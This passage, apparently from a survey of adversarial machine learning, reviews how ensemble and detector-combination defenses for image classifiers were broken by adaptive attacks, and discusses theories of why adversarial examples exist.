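Defeating the complete detector takes 23% more distortion than defeating color reduction alone on MNIST, but 36% less on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is odd because an image that gets past the complete detector receives nearly the same probabilities with and without color reduction, so it should almost always defeat color reduction alone as well. The CIFAR-10 figure for color reduction alone, 0.945, must therefore be too high. The attack on color reduction was probably weak, since it found images that survived the rounding only by chance, while the filtered copy guided the combined attack toward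 images that survive crude processing. All these figures are upper bounds on the smallest distortion that works, so a difference between two of them may come from the attacks rather than the defenses.

The detector's score measures the largest difference between any two of the three sets of probabilities, and a higher score means an image is more likely to have been altered. The altered CIFAR-10 images averaged 0.168, lower than the 0.225 average for the original photographs.

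He et al. call the distortion of 4.76 on MNIST very small, but it is above the level at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice, so the MNIST version of the defense does make attacks more visible. An attacker may not need a tailored attack, since *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports getting past the complete detector, with little visible distortion, by using stronger settings of existing attacks.

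### A generalist and twenty specialists

Abbasi and Gagné's 2017 specialists+1 defense uses 21 classifiers to recognize ten digits. A generalist classifies all ten. Each digit also has two specialists: one trained only on the digits that the one-step FGSM attack most often turns it into, and one trained only on the rest. If the generalist and every specialist trained on a given digit choose that digit, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system takes a majority vote and flags the image as suspicious if the vote is split. Abbasi and Gagné found that static attacks usually split the vote.

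To get a unanimous wrong answer, He and colleagues picked a wrong label $y^*$ at random for each image and minimized

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j:\; y^* \in U_j} J(F_j(x'), y^*)$$

where $U_j$ is the set of digits that classifier $F_j$ knows, and $J$ is a penalty that shrinks as $F_j$ comes closer to answering $y^*$. The sum leaves out specialists that don't know $y^*$, because the voting rule doesn't require their agreement. Every attack succeeded, with all the relevant classifiers agreeing on the wrong digit, so the system reported its highest possible confidence.

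The average distortion was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier. This comparison may overstate the ensemble's strength, because the single-classifier figure appears to be the 1.38 from the feature-squeezing tests, where any wrong label would do, and reaching a label chosen in advance is harder. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on a different digit network needed a distortion of 2.05, and 2.50 is only 22% more.

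The specialists didn't help much with the mistakes they were designed around, either. In 33 of the attacks, the random target was a digit that FGSM often produces from the original. Those attacks needed an average distortion of 1.86, less than the average for all attacks. He et al. did not test the CIFAR-10 version because its accuracy was too low and its votes were often split on unaltered images.

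### Three unrelated detectors

The last combination joins the detectors from Gong's and Metzen's groups with Feinman's density detector, on CIFAR-10, and rejects an image if any of them flags it. The attack is the one from the ten-detector study with a small change. In the formula for $G$, the detector's output becomes the highest of the three outputs:

$$D(x) = \max\big(D_1(x), D_2(x), D_3(x)\big)$$

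At each step, the search targets whichever detector is closest to flagging the image or, if any already flag it, the one furthest past its threshold. If $D(x)$ is negative, none of the three detectors has flagged the image. The average distortion rose from 0.11 for the unprotected network to 0.18, which is still imperceptible and, according to He and colleagues, not much more than it takes to evade the strongest detector alone.

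They suspected that transfer was making the attacker's job easier, so they prepared examples against one detector at a time and tried them on the others:

| Prepared against | Also fools Gong | Also fools Metzen | Also fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Only two of the numbers outside the diagonal are high, 92% and 96%, so transfer doesn't explain everything. Both involve Feinman's density detector, which barely works on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner found that it scored 80% of adversarial examples there as more normal than the original images. Because it would accept most adversarial examples wherever they came from, the two high numbers are weak evidence of a shared flaw.

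Gong's and Metzen's detectors each catch about half of the examples prepared against the other, so an attacker who knew about only one would often fail. Combining them therefore adds some protection against such an attacker, though far less than independent detectors with low miss rates would. An attacker who knows about all three detectors does not have to rely on transfer, because they can search from the start for examples that evade all three.

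### How much can three combinations prove?

Warren He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defenses is not enough to produce a strong one. They tested three combinations on at most 100 images per dataset, all of them small images of digits or 32 × 32 photographs. The results refute the idea that combining defenses is sufficient by itself, but they don't rule out that some other combination works.

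Feature squeezing also nearly tripled the average distortion an attacker needed on CIFAR-10, from 0.214 to 0.601. That is slightly above 0.5, the ℓ2 budget that later became standard for the dataset, so under today's usual test this attack would have left the defense with some robust accuracy. A better attack might have left none. The attack on the three unrelated detectors needed only 0.18, well within that budget.

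### Athena's 72 weak defenses

The most direct reply came from Meng, Su and colleagues at the University of South Carolina, who argued in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* that earlier combinations had failed because they contained too few defenses. They said these combinations used fewer than three, which is not quite right, since specialists+1 used 21 classifiers. But no earlier combination was as varied as their system, Athena.

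Each weak defense in Athena is an ordinary classifier trained on images altered by the same transformation, such as rotation, shifting, blurring or compression. To classify a new image, the system applies each transformation, passes the result to the matching classifier, and takes a majority vote or averages the outputs. Athena has 72 weak defenses for MNIST and, in the revised version of the paper, *ATHENA* (2020), 22 for CIFAR-100. The hope is that a change tuned to fool a network on upright digits will not survive rotation, and that one that does will not survive blurring.

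To motivate Athena's design, Meng and colleagues plotted the accuracy of an ideal ensemble that counts as right whenever at least one member is right. On the strongest examples from an attack called DeepFool, its accuracy rose from 57% to 95% as they added members. No real system can identify which member is right, however, and none of Athena's voting rules got above 50% on the same examples.

They tested four kinds of attacker, who differ in how much they know:

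| What the attacker knows | Dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the undefended classifier | MNIST | In the best case, accuracy rises from 3.43% without Athena to 98.56% with it |
| The network design and Athena's answers to queries | CIFAR-100 | Examples transfer about 26% less often than to an undefended classifier |
| All 72 members but not the voting rule | MNIST | Majority vote falls from 99.44% to 16% |
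| Everything | MNIST | Majority vote falls to 6% |
| Everything | CIFAR-100 | 71.8% of altered images fool the majority vote |

Athena performed impressively against uninformed attackers. On CIFAR-100, it made fewer errors than PGD adversarial training in most of these tests. But the attacks were static and prepared on the undefended classifier, while adversarial training is meant to withstand direct attacks on the hardened network.

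The figures for fully informed attackers are harder to interpret because the attacks made very large changes. On MNIST, the change could be as large as the image itself, which is enough to erase a digit, so the 6% is not evidence that small changes defeat Athena. On CIFAR-100, the strongest altered images differed from the originals by 22% of the original's ℓ2 norm. For a photograph of medium brightness, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 6, more than three times what an attacker can reach by changing every pixel value by 8/255.

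Such large changes may reflect a weak attack more than a strong defense. The attack ran one-step FGSM on one member at a time, adding each resulting change to the image, until it had fooled enough members or reached the limit. It never minimized a single loss covering all the members, which is how He and colleagues had attacked the specialists. Meng and colleagues also tried an attack that averages over the members and over random transformations. This attack succeeded more often the more members the attacker knew about, without needing larger changes.

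The Athena paper also argues that attacking the system is slow and that the altered images are easy to detect. The strongest CIFAR-100 examples took 34 seconds each to prepare, about 170 times as long as attacking the undefended classifier, and the strongest digit examples took ten minutes. That would deter someone who needs millions of altered images but would do little to deter someone who needs one, and the defender has to run 22 or 72 networks on every input. As evidence that the images are easy to detect, the paper reports that a publicly available detector from Feinman's group caught 89.8% of the digit examples made by the fully informed attacker. But those examples weren't designed to evade the detector, and Carlini and Wagner had already defeated both of that group's methods in 2017. Adding the detector to Athena and multiplying their error rates assumes that the two fail independently,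 an assumption that adaptive attacks had already refuted.

### An outside test of the same design

*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) independently tested Athena's design, mainly on MNIST. It divided the 72 transformations into 14 that can be undone exactly (shifts, flips and quarter or half turns) and 58 that can't, such as blurring and compression.

Ensemble members trained on reversibly transformed images are easy to attack. For the member trained on upside-down digits, the attacker turns the image upside down, runs PGD on that member, turns the result back, and submits it to the whole ensemble. On average, about 60% of the PGD examples made for one member also fooled another, even though the two were trained on differently transformed images.

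An attacker can therefore concentrate on the member whose adversarial examples transfer best, which here was the one trained on digits shifted up and to the left. Attacking that member alone, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3, cut the accuracy of the 14-member majority vote from 99.70% to 16.74%. Mądry's single adversarially trained digit network kept 89.3% accuracy under the same limit, even though the attacks targeted it directly.

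Liao and colleagues also built an attack that combines the changes computed for all the ensemble's members, giving slightly more weight to members whose examples transfer well. After each round, it drops the members it has fooled. The attack left the ensemble with almost the same accuracy, 16.65%, using about half the distortion.

Their measurements help explain why Athena had looked so good against the Carlini and Wagner attack. That attack makes the smallest change that fools one particular network, so even a slight disturbance can undo it. In the digit tests, its examples transferred between members only 4% to 14% of the time, on average. An attack that produces the smallest distortions can be one of the weakest against a different network. Meng and colleagues had considered the Carlini and Wagner attack the strongest in the literature and were surprised that each of their transformations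 recovered nearly all of the correct labels.

The results for the 58 irreversible transformations are less conclusive. Ensembles built from them kept about 50% accuracy against PGD examples generated on an ordinary digit network. Adding the first 14 to the reversible ensemble raised its accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and adding more helped little. Liao and colleagues infer that the number of members matters little and that any robustness comes from the irreversible transformations.

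Accuracy stayed almost flat as the ensemble grew, which is good evidence for the first half of their claim. The evidence for the second half is weaker. They considered it impossible to carry a change back through a blur or a compression step, so they attacked these ensembles only by transfer, although BPDA, which was designed for such steps, had been available since 2018. The irreversible transformations may look more robust only because the attacks on them were indirect.

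### Transformations in a random order

Another way to combine weak defenses is to apply several in a row and change the selection every time, as Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) does. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), BaRT, introduced in 2019, draws a random set of transformations from ten groups, including compression, swirling, noise and zooming, and applies them in random order with random settings. BaRT's designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses on ImageNet.

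An attacker can often defeat a randomized defense without predicting which transformation it will apply. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested simpler defenses of this type, such as adding random noise to the image. When an attacker guessed one strong defense and made images to fool it, those images often fooled the others too. The best randomized defense kept about 24% accuracy.

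Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT with 26 transformations and tested it on Imagenette, ten classes of ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16/255. Accuracy under attack was 52.32% with the original evaluation's method, which was BPDA with small networks trained to imitate each transformation. Accuracy fell to 36.49% when the backward pass treated the transformations as if they did nothing, and to 25.24% when the attack used the exact gradient wherever one exists.

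The imitations worked worse than no imitation. Each output pixel of an imitating network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so it could not reproduce a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further. One bad imitation in a chain of transformations can spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

To be fair to the idea, Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest version they could. They restricted it to transformations with usable gradients and had an automatic search tune how often and how strongly each one applies. The standard attack, which averages the gradient over random draws, left 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette. They improved this attack in three ways:

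- It averages the logits over the random draws before computing the loss, which makes the gradient less noisy.
- It gives more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through the network's skip connections, a technique originally meant to help examples transfer.
- It carries momentum from earlier steps, averaged over several rates of decay.

The full attack reduced accuracy to 6.34%, compared with 51% without momentum and 23% with momentum alone. AutoAttack reduced it only to 85.46%, even when averaging over random draws, partly because it stops at the first misclassification. Against a randomized defense, that misclassification may occur on only one random draw. This illustrates why RobustBench excludes randomized defenses from its leaderboard.

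The tuned defense did better on CIFAR-10, where it kept 29.91% accuracy at 8/255, but PGD adversarial training reached 45.30%. Combining the two defenses worked less well than adversarial training alone. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained the tuned defense on examples from a 50-step version of their attack, it reached 8.68% on Imagenette and 41.30% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.10% and 45.30% for adversarial training without random transformations. The transformations make strong examples hard to find during training as well. The attack needs more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levels off, and training on an attack that long would take too much computation.

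## Does training the members of an ensemble to differ help?

Training Athena's networks on differently altered images was meant to give them different weaknesses, but many attacks still transferred between them. A more direct approach is to measure how much the members' weaknesses overlap and penalize that overlap during training.

Training the members to differ could force an attacker to make a larger change to the image. Suppose an ensemble consists of $K$ linear classifiers that are equally confident about an image and equally sensitive to changes. If their weights are identical, one small change fools them all. If their weights are perpendicular, a change that fools one doesn't change the others' scores, so the attacker has to add together $K$ separate changes to fool them all. The ℓ2 length of the total is $\sqrt{K}$ times that of one change, or 1.7 times for three members and 2.8 times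 for eight.

A 2.8-fold increase in the distortion needed to fool a classifier would be a real gain, but from a very low starting point. In Carlini and Wagner's detector tests, fooling an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier took an average ℓ2 distortion of 0.17. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives about 0.48, which is still within the usual budget of 0.5.

### Ensemble Diversity

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three small networks together and averaged their probabilities. Making the members disagree about the right answer would have lowered accuracy, so they measured diversity only on the wrong classes:

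$$\text{diversity} = \det(M^\top M)$$

Each column of $M$ lists one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if the columns are perpendicular and 0 if any two are the same. Training rewards the logarithm of the determinant and the entropy (evenness) of the averaged prediction. Without the entropy term, the best solution would put all the probability on the true class, leaving none for the wrong classes.

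With three members and ten classes, each member would ideally spread its leftover probability over its own three wrong classes. For a picture of a dog, one member might use car, frog and ship, and another plane, truck and cat. An attack that pushes the first member toward "frog" should then do little to push the second toward it.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy under PGD for their ensemble, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary one. Their PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could move a pixel value by no more than the budget. A value that started at one end of the allowed range could move no further than the middle.

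Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attack had not converged, partly because an almost identical attack that starts from the original image often did better. They kept PGD and improved its settings one at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts | 7% |
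| Second attack added | 5% |
| Second attack repeated | 0% |

The second attack, by Brendel and Bethge, works inward from a misclassified image, as the Boundary Attack does.

Tramèr and colleagues also thought it suspicious that the ensemble had beaten adversarial training, by 30.4% to 27.8% at a budget of 0.02, but those two figures come from different attacks. Under PGD, Pang and colleagues had reported 32.8% for adversarial training, slightly ahead of the ensemble.

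### Error Correcting Codes

Engineers protect a message from noise by sending extra bits, chosen so that a few errors can't turn one message into another. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, applied this idea to labels. In one version, each class has a codeword of 32 values, all +1 or −1, and any two codewords differ in 16 places. Four separate networks each produce eight of the values, and the system chooses the class whose codeword fits best:

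$$p_k = \frac{\max(\sigma(z) \cdot C_k,\ 0)}{\sum_i \max(\sigma(z) \cdot C_i,\ 0)}$$

Here $C_k$ is the codeword for class $k$, and $\sigma(z)$ is the networks' combined output, squeezed to between −1 and 1. If every output were exactly +1 or −1, an attacker could make a wrong class win only by flipping at least nine of the 16 positions where that class's codeword differs from the true class's. No network produces more than eight of these, so the attacker would have to fool at least two networks. The networks also learn different tasks, because each position in the code splits the classes into two groups differently.

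Verma and Swami reported that their ensemble reached 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 0.031, ten points above Mądry's network. The ensemble had 89.1% clean accuracy, used about one-seventeenth as many parameters as Mądry's network, and had no adversarial training. They argued that the ensemble did not mask gradients, because its accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew.

Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve, because accuracy was still almost 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image gray. They traced this to the code, which squeezed the outputs, took logarithms, and applied a softmax before the attack's loss took another logarithm. This sequence is numerically very unstable and probably ruined the gradients.

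When the evaluators removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and switched to Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss, accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five starts for each, and kept any image that fooled the ensemble along the way. This reduced accuracy to less than 5%. The code had made the attacker's calculations difficult without making the four networks hard to fool together.

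### EMPIR

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) relies on differences in numerical precision. Its ensemble takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two whose weights and internal signals are rounded to a few bits. A two-bit signal can take only four values, so a small change to the image may disappear in the rounding. The ordinary network is meant to make up for the low-precision networks' lower accuracy on clean images. Training has no explicit term for diversity, and apart from precision the members differ only in their random starting weights.

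On CIFAR-10, EMPIR averaged 26.78% accuracy over four attacks, compared with 11.58% for a single undefended network. Most of the difference came from the Carlini and Wagner attack, under which EMPIR kept 48.51% accuracy. Under PGD with a budget of 0.1, three times the usual one, EMPIR kept 13.55% and the undefended network 10.69%, although a good attack at that budget should reduce the undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero.

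Sen and colleagues had not designed an attack for EMPIR. Tramèr and colleagues tried the simplest one they could think of, averaging the three networks' probabilities and running 100 steps of PGD on the result. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. A larger budget can't make an attack harder, so the original 13.55%, measured at a larger budget, was too high by at least 12 points.

The averaged loss was the wrong one for attacking a majority vote, because the attacker needs to fool only two of the three members. Tramèr and colleagues knew this but did not improve the attack because it already worked so well.

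### Different gradients, different features

Other designs try to separate the members' weaknesses more directly. One of them, GAL, trains members so that their gradients point in different directions. *TRS* (2021) shows why that is not enough, with an upper limit on how often a targeted attack transfers from one model to another:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\Big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

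The numerator adds the two models' average losses on ordinary images. In the denominator, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label before the attack, $B$ is the largest gradient, and $\beta$ caps how quickly the gradients can change from one image to the next. $S$ is the greatest similarity between the two models' gradients, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The limit applies only to budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive.

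Making the gradients perpendicular instead of identical lowers the bracket only from 2 to 1.71. The other terms matter too. If gradients can change abruptly, two models' decision boundaries may almost touch even though their gradients are perpendicular nearly everywhere.

TRS therefore penalizes both similar gradients between members and large gradients anywhere near a training image. On CIFAR-10 it kept 50.5% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01 and 15.1% at 0.02. A version that penalized only similar gradients scored 56.1% under one-step FGSM at 0.02 but 0.0% under PGD at 0.01. Penalizing large gradients also makes each member harder to fool alone, so some of TRS's advantage may come from the robustness of individual members rather than their diversity.

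Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, worked with the features that networks use. Networks trained on the same images tend to rely on the same faint patterns, which helps explain why attacks transfer. DVERGE tries to give each member different ones:

1. Take an image of a dog and an image of a truck.
2. Alter the truck slightly until one member's inner signals resemble those it produces for the dog. A person still sees a truck.
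3. Train the other members to label the altered image "truck".

DVERGE trains its members in turn, and all of them keep changing, whereas ensemble adversarial training uses fixed networks to make a single new one more robust. A DVERGE member never trains on attacks against itself, so it can keep using fragile patterns as long as the others use different ones. This keeps clean accuracy high.

Only 3% to 6% of successful attacks on one member of a three-network DVERGE ensemble also fooled another. For Ensemble Diversity, the figure was 60% to 70%. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for ensembles of eight networks at a budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255:

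| Training | No attack | Transferred from ordinary ensembles | Transferred from the same defense | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | Not tested | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | Not tested | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | Not tested | 40.8% |

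DVERGE gave substantial protection against transferred attacks in a demanding test. Yang and colleagues made 30 altered versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble got all 30 right. But they measured the 65.0% accuracy against an attacker who prepares examples on ordinary ensembles. An attacker who knows the training method and trains a separate DVERGE ensemble cuts accuracy to 32.0%, and one who has the defended ensemble's weights cuts it to 10.7%.

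The ensemble's accuracy under white-box attack can be low even though attacks rarely transfer between members. As with combined detectors, a white-box attacker searches from the start for images that fool the whole ensemble, and a low transfer rate doesn't mean such images are rare.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DVERGE needs adversarial training to resist white-box attacks. Compared with adversarial training alone, combining the two raised clean accuracy by 5.6 points and slightly improved protection against transferred attacks, but lowered accuracy under white-box attack by eight points. They suggest that small networks have limited capacity, so learning varied fragile patterns leaves less room for robust ones.

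### Drawing one member at random

An ensemble can also pick one member at random for each image instead of combining all their answers. The attacker must choose the altered image before the draw. Suppose the attacker can fool either of two members, but no single change fools both. A defender who always uses the same member gets the image wrong every time, while one who picks between the two with equal probability gets it right half the time.

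In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) trace the theoretical case for randomized ensembles to Pinot and colleagues (2020), who treated defense as a game and showed that, for any fixed classifier, some randomized classifier does better against an attacker who doesn't randomize. Pinot and colleagues also trained two-member ensembles that appeared to beat a single adversarially trained network by about 15 points on CIFAR-10. Only one member runs on each image, so the extra protection seemed to need almost no extra computation.

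Their test ran PGD on the members' average loss, the standard way to handle randomness. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two linear members each give the true class a score of 0.8, and a member answers wrongly when its score falls below zero. The members' weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1.

An attacker who uses the whole budget on the first member lowers its score to −0.2, so the random draw gives the wrong answer half the time. An attacker who follows the average gradient moves diagonally and lowers both scores by 0.71, to 0.09, so both members still answer correctly. With the usual loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, the average loss is 0.65 after the diagonal change and 0.58 after the change aimed at the first member. Even a perfect search for the highest average loss would therefore choose the diagonal change,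 which causes no errors.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that PGD on the average loss can miss an adversarial example in this way. They also warn that training members to have different gradients can make the problem worse, because the average direction may then work poorly against every member.

Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be drawn. The version for linear classifiers adds a change large enough to fool that member if the budget allows, shrinks the total change to fit the budget, and keeps the result unless the ensemble's expected accuracy has risen. Under ARC, the two-member ensembles were less robust than a single adversarially trained network for all five network designs shown for CIFAR-10.

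The theorem survives this result. It says that a better randomized classifier exists, without guaranteeing that a particular training method will find it.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that builds an ensemble from a single network. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise and color changes, and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of scores.

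A rule called CrossMax combines these scores. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is zero. The final score for a class is its third-highest across the layers, so one or two layers that score a wrong class highly can't determine the result alone.

The defense needed no adversarial training and only one pass through the network. Its designers reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and higher figures with adversarial training added. They also had a kind of evidence that most broken defenses lacked. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced visible cat-like features. This suggested that the gradients were useful and that the network relied on patterns people recognize.

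In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked the original test by replacing the network's last layer with one built so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to support the robustness claim. Plots of the loss also showed sharp spikes, most of which came from the defense's random changes to the image.

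Their main step was to replace CrossMax with a plain average, attack that version, and try the resulting images on the real defense. The table follows one of their attacks as they strengthened it:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Prepared without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
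| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Images prepared without CrossMax worked much better than direct attacks. The opposite should have happened if CrossMax had been making the network robust, so it was masking the gradient. The cat-like pictures are weak evidence of robustness. Robust networks often have gradients that people can interpret, but ME-Net had them too, and neither ME-Net nor this defense resists tailored attacks well.

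The evaluators made a serious mistake of their own in an earlier version of the paper. Their attack ran in stages and measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final changes could be ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the bug, and the table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

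The corrected figures come from 100 test images per dataset and are uncertain by one or two points, which is precise enough to refute accuracies of 62% and 48%. The evaluators trained their networks with the designers' public code, and these networks scored 61.8% instead of 72% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The highest claims were for larger and adversarially trained versions that were not public, so outsiders could not test them.

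### Pairing an accurate network with a robust one

The ensembles that do best in public tests contain an adversarially trained member. MixedNUTS combines a very accurate ordinary network, a ResNet-152, with an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. RobustBench lists it alongside single networks of similar size to the robust member, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and all trained with 50 million synthetic images:

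| Defense | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 alone | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 alone (a modified design) | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing (similar pair plus a mixing network) | 95.23% | 68.06% |

MixedNUTS makes about 29% fewer mistakes on unaltered images than either single network but loses roughly one percentage point of robust accuracy. That is a good tradeoff for a system that mostly processes unaltered images. The robustness must come almost entirely from the adversarially trained member, since an ordinary network alone would score about 0% under the same attacks.

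Adding more adversarially trained members does not seem to help much either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, increasing the number from three to eight raised accuracy under white-box attack from 48.2% to 48.9%. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, the highest-ranked combination of separate networks was MixedNUTS, in sixth place. The list had no entries from after 2024, so it gives little information about newer ensembles.

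## Is the failure built into the problem, and can robustness be proved instead?

So many defenses have failed that the fault may lie in the problem itself. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
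- The data are sufficient, but finding it takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Researchers have not settled the matter. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still reports no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

### Fragile features that really do predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that vulnerable networks are doing what their training rewards. Training favors any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see. For a two-class problem with labels $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $f$, a number computed from the image, useful if

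$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

and robust if it is still useful after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test helps on ordinary images, and an attacker can reverse it. To find out whether photographs contain such features, they ran this experiment:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a wrong class, such as "cat".
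2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store it with the label "cat". To a person, it is a mislabeled dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test that network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
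| Altered, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong class fixed (every dog becomes "cat") | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing, because with random classes a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the alteration strengthened. Here, a network that had learned the dogs' visible features would label every test dog "cat" and score close to zero. The 43.7% must therefore come from the tiny changes, which carry real information about cats.

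This account also explains transfer, because a change that reverses a fragile feature fools every network that has learned that feature. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. As the account predicts, the designs that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, though five designs is a small sample.

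If the account is right, adding a filter or detector to an ordinary network does not change the network's reliance on fragile features. Adversarial training penalizes that reliance but somewhat reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

Fragile features can't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and notes that the theory doesn't address them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that even networks with random weights, which have learned no features, have adversarial examples.

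A rival explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a small but real image network, they tested only the second effect and found that adversarial training changed superposition. That leaves open whether removing superposition would make such a network robust.

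### Errors are never far away in high dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a synthetic task in which a network classifies points by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet a gradient search starting from points on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

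In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. A region covering 1% of the surface therefore reaches nearly to the equator, even if it is packed as tightly as possible around a pole. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy, $n$ is the number of dimensions, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. With one error in ten million it is still only about 0.23. No training method can beat this limit except by making fewer errors.

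The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Such a classifier is easy to build for this task because it only has to measure the point's distance from the center, and one of the networks Gilmer and colleagues trained learned to do this.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to images whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. A random image from that class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

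$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

$U_c$ measures how tightly the class is concentrated. It is 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values, in which case at least 99.97% of them are vulnerable at $\epsilon = 1$.

Photographs are far from evenly spread. If a class of CIFAR-10-sized images used only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, $U_c$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until $\epsilon$ reached about 18, compared with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even when $U_c$ is 1.

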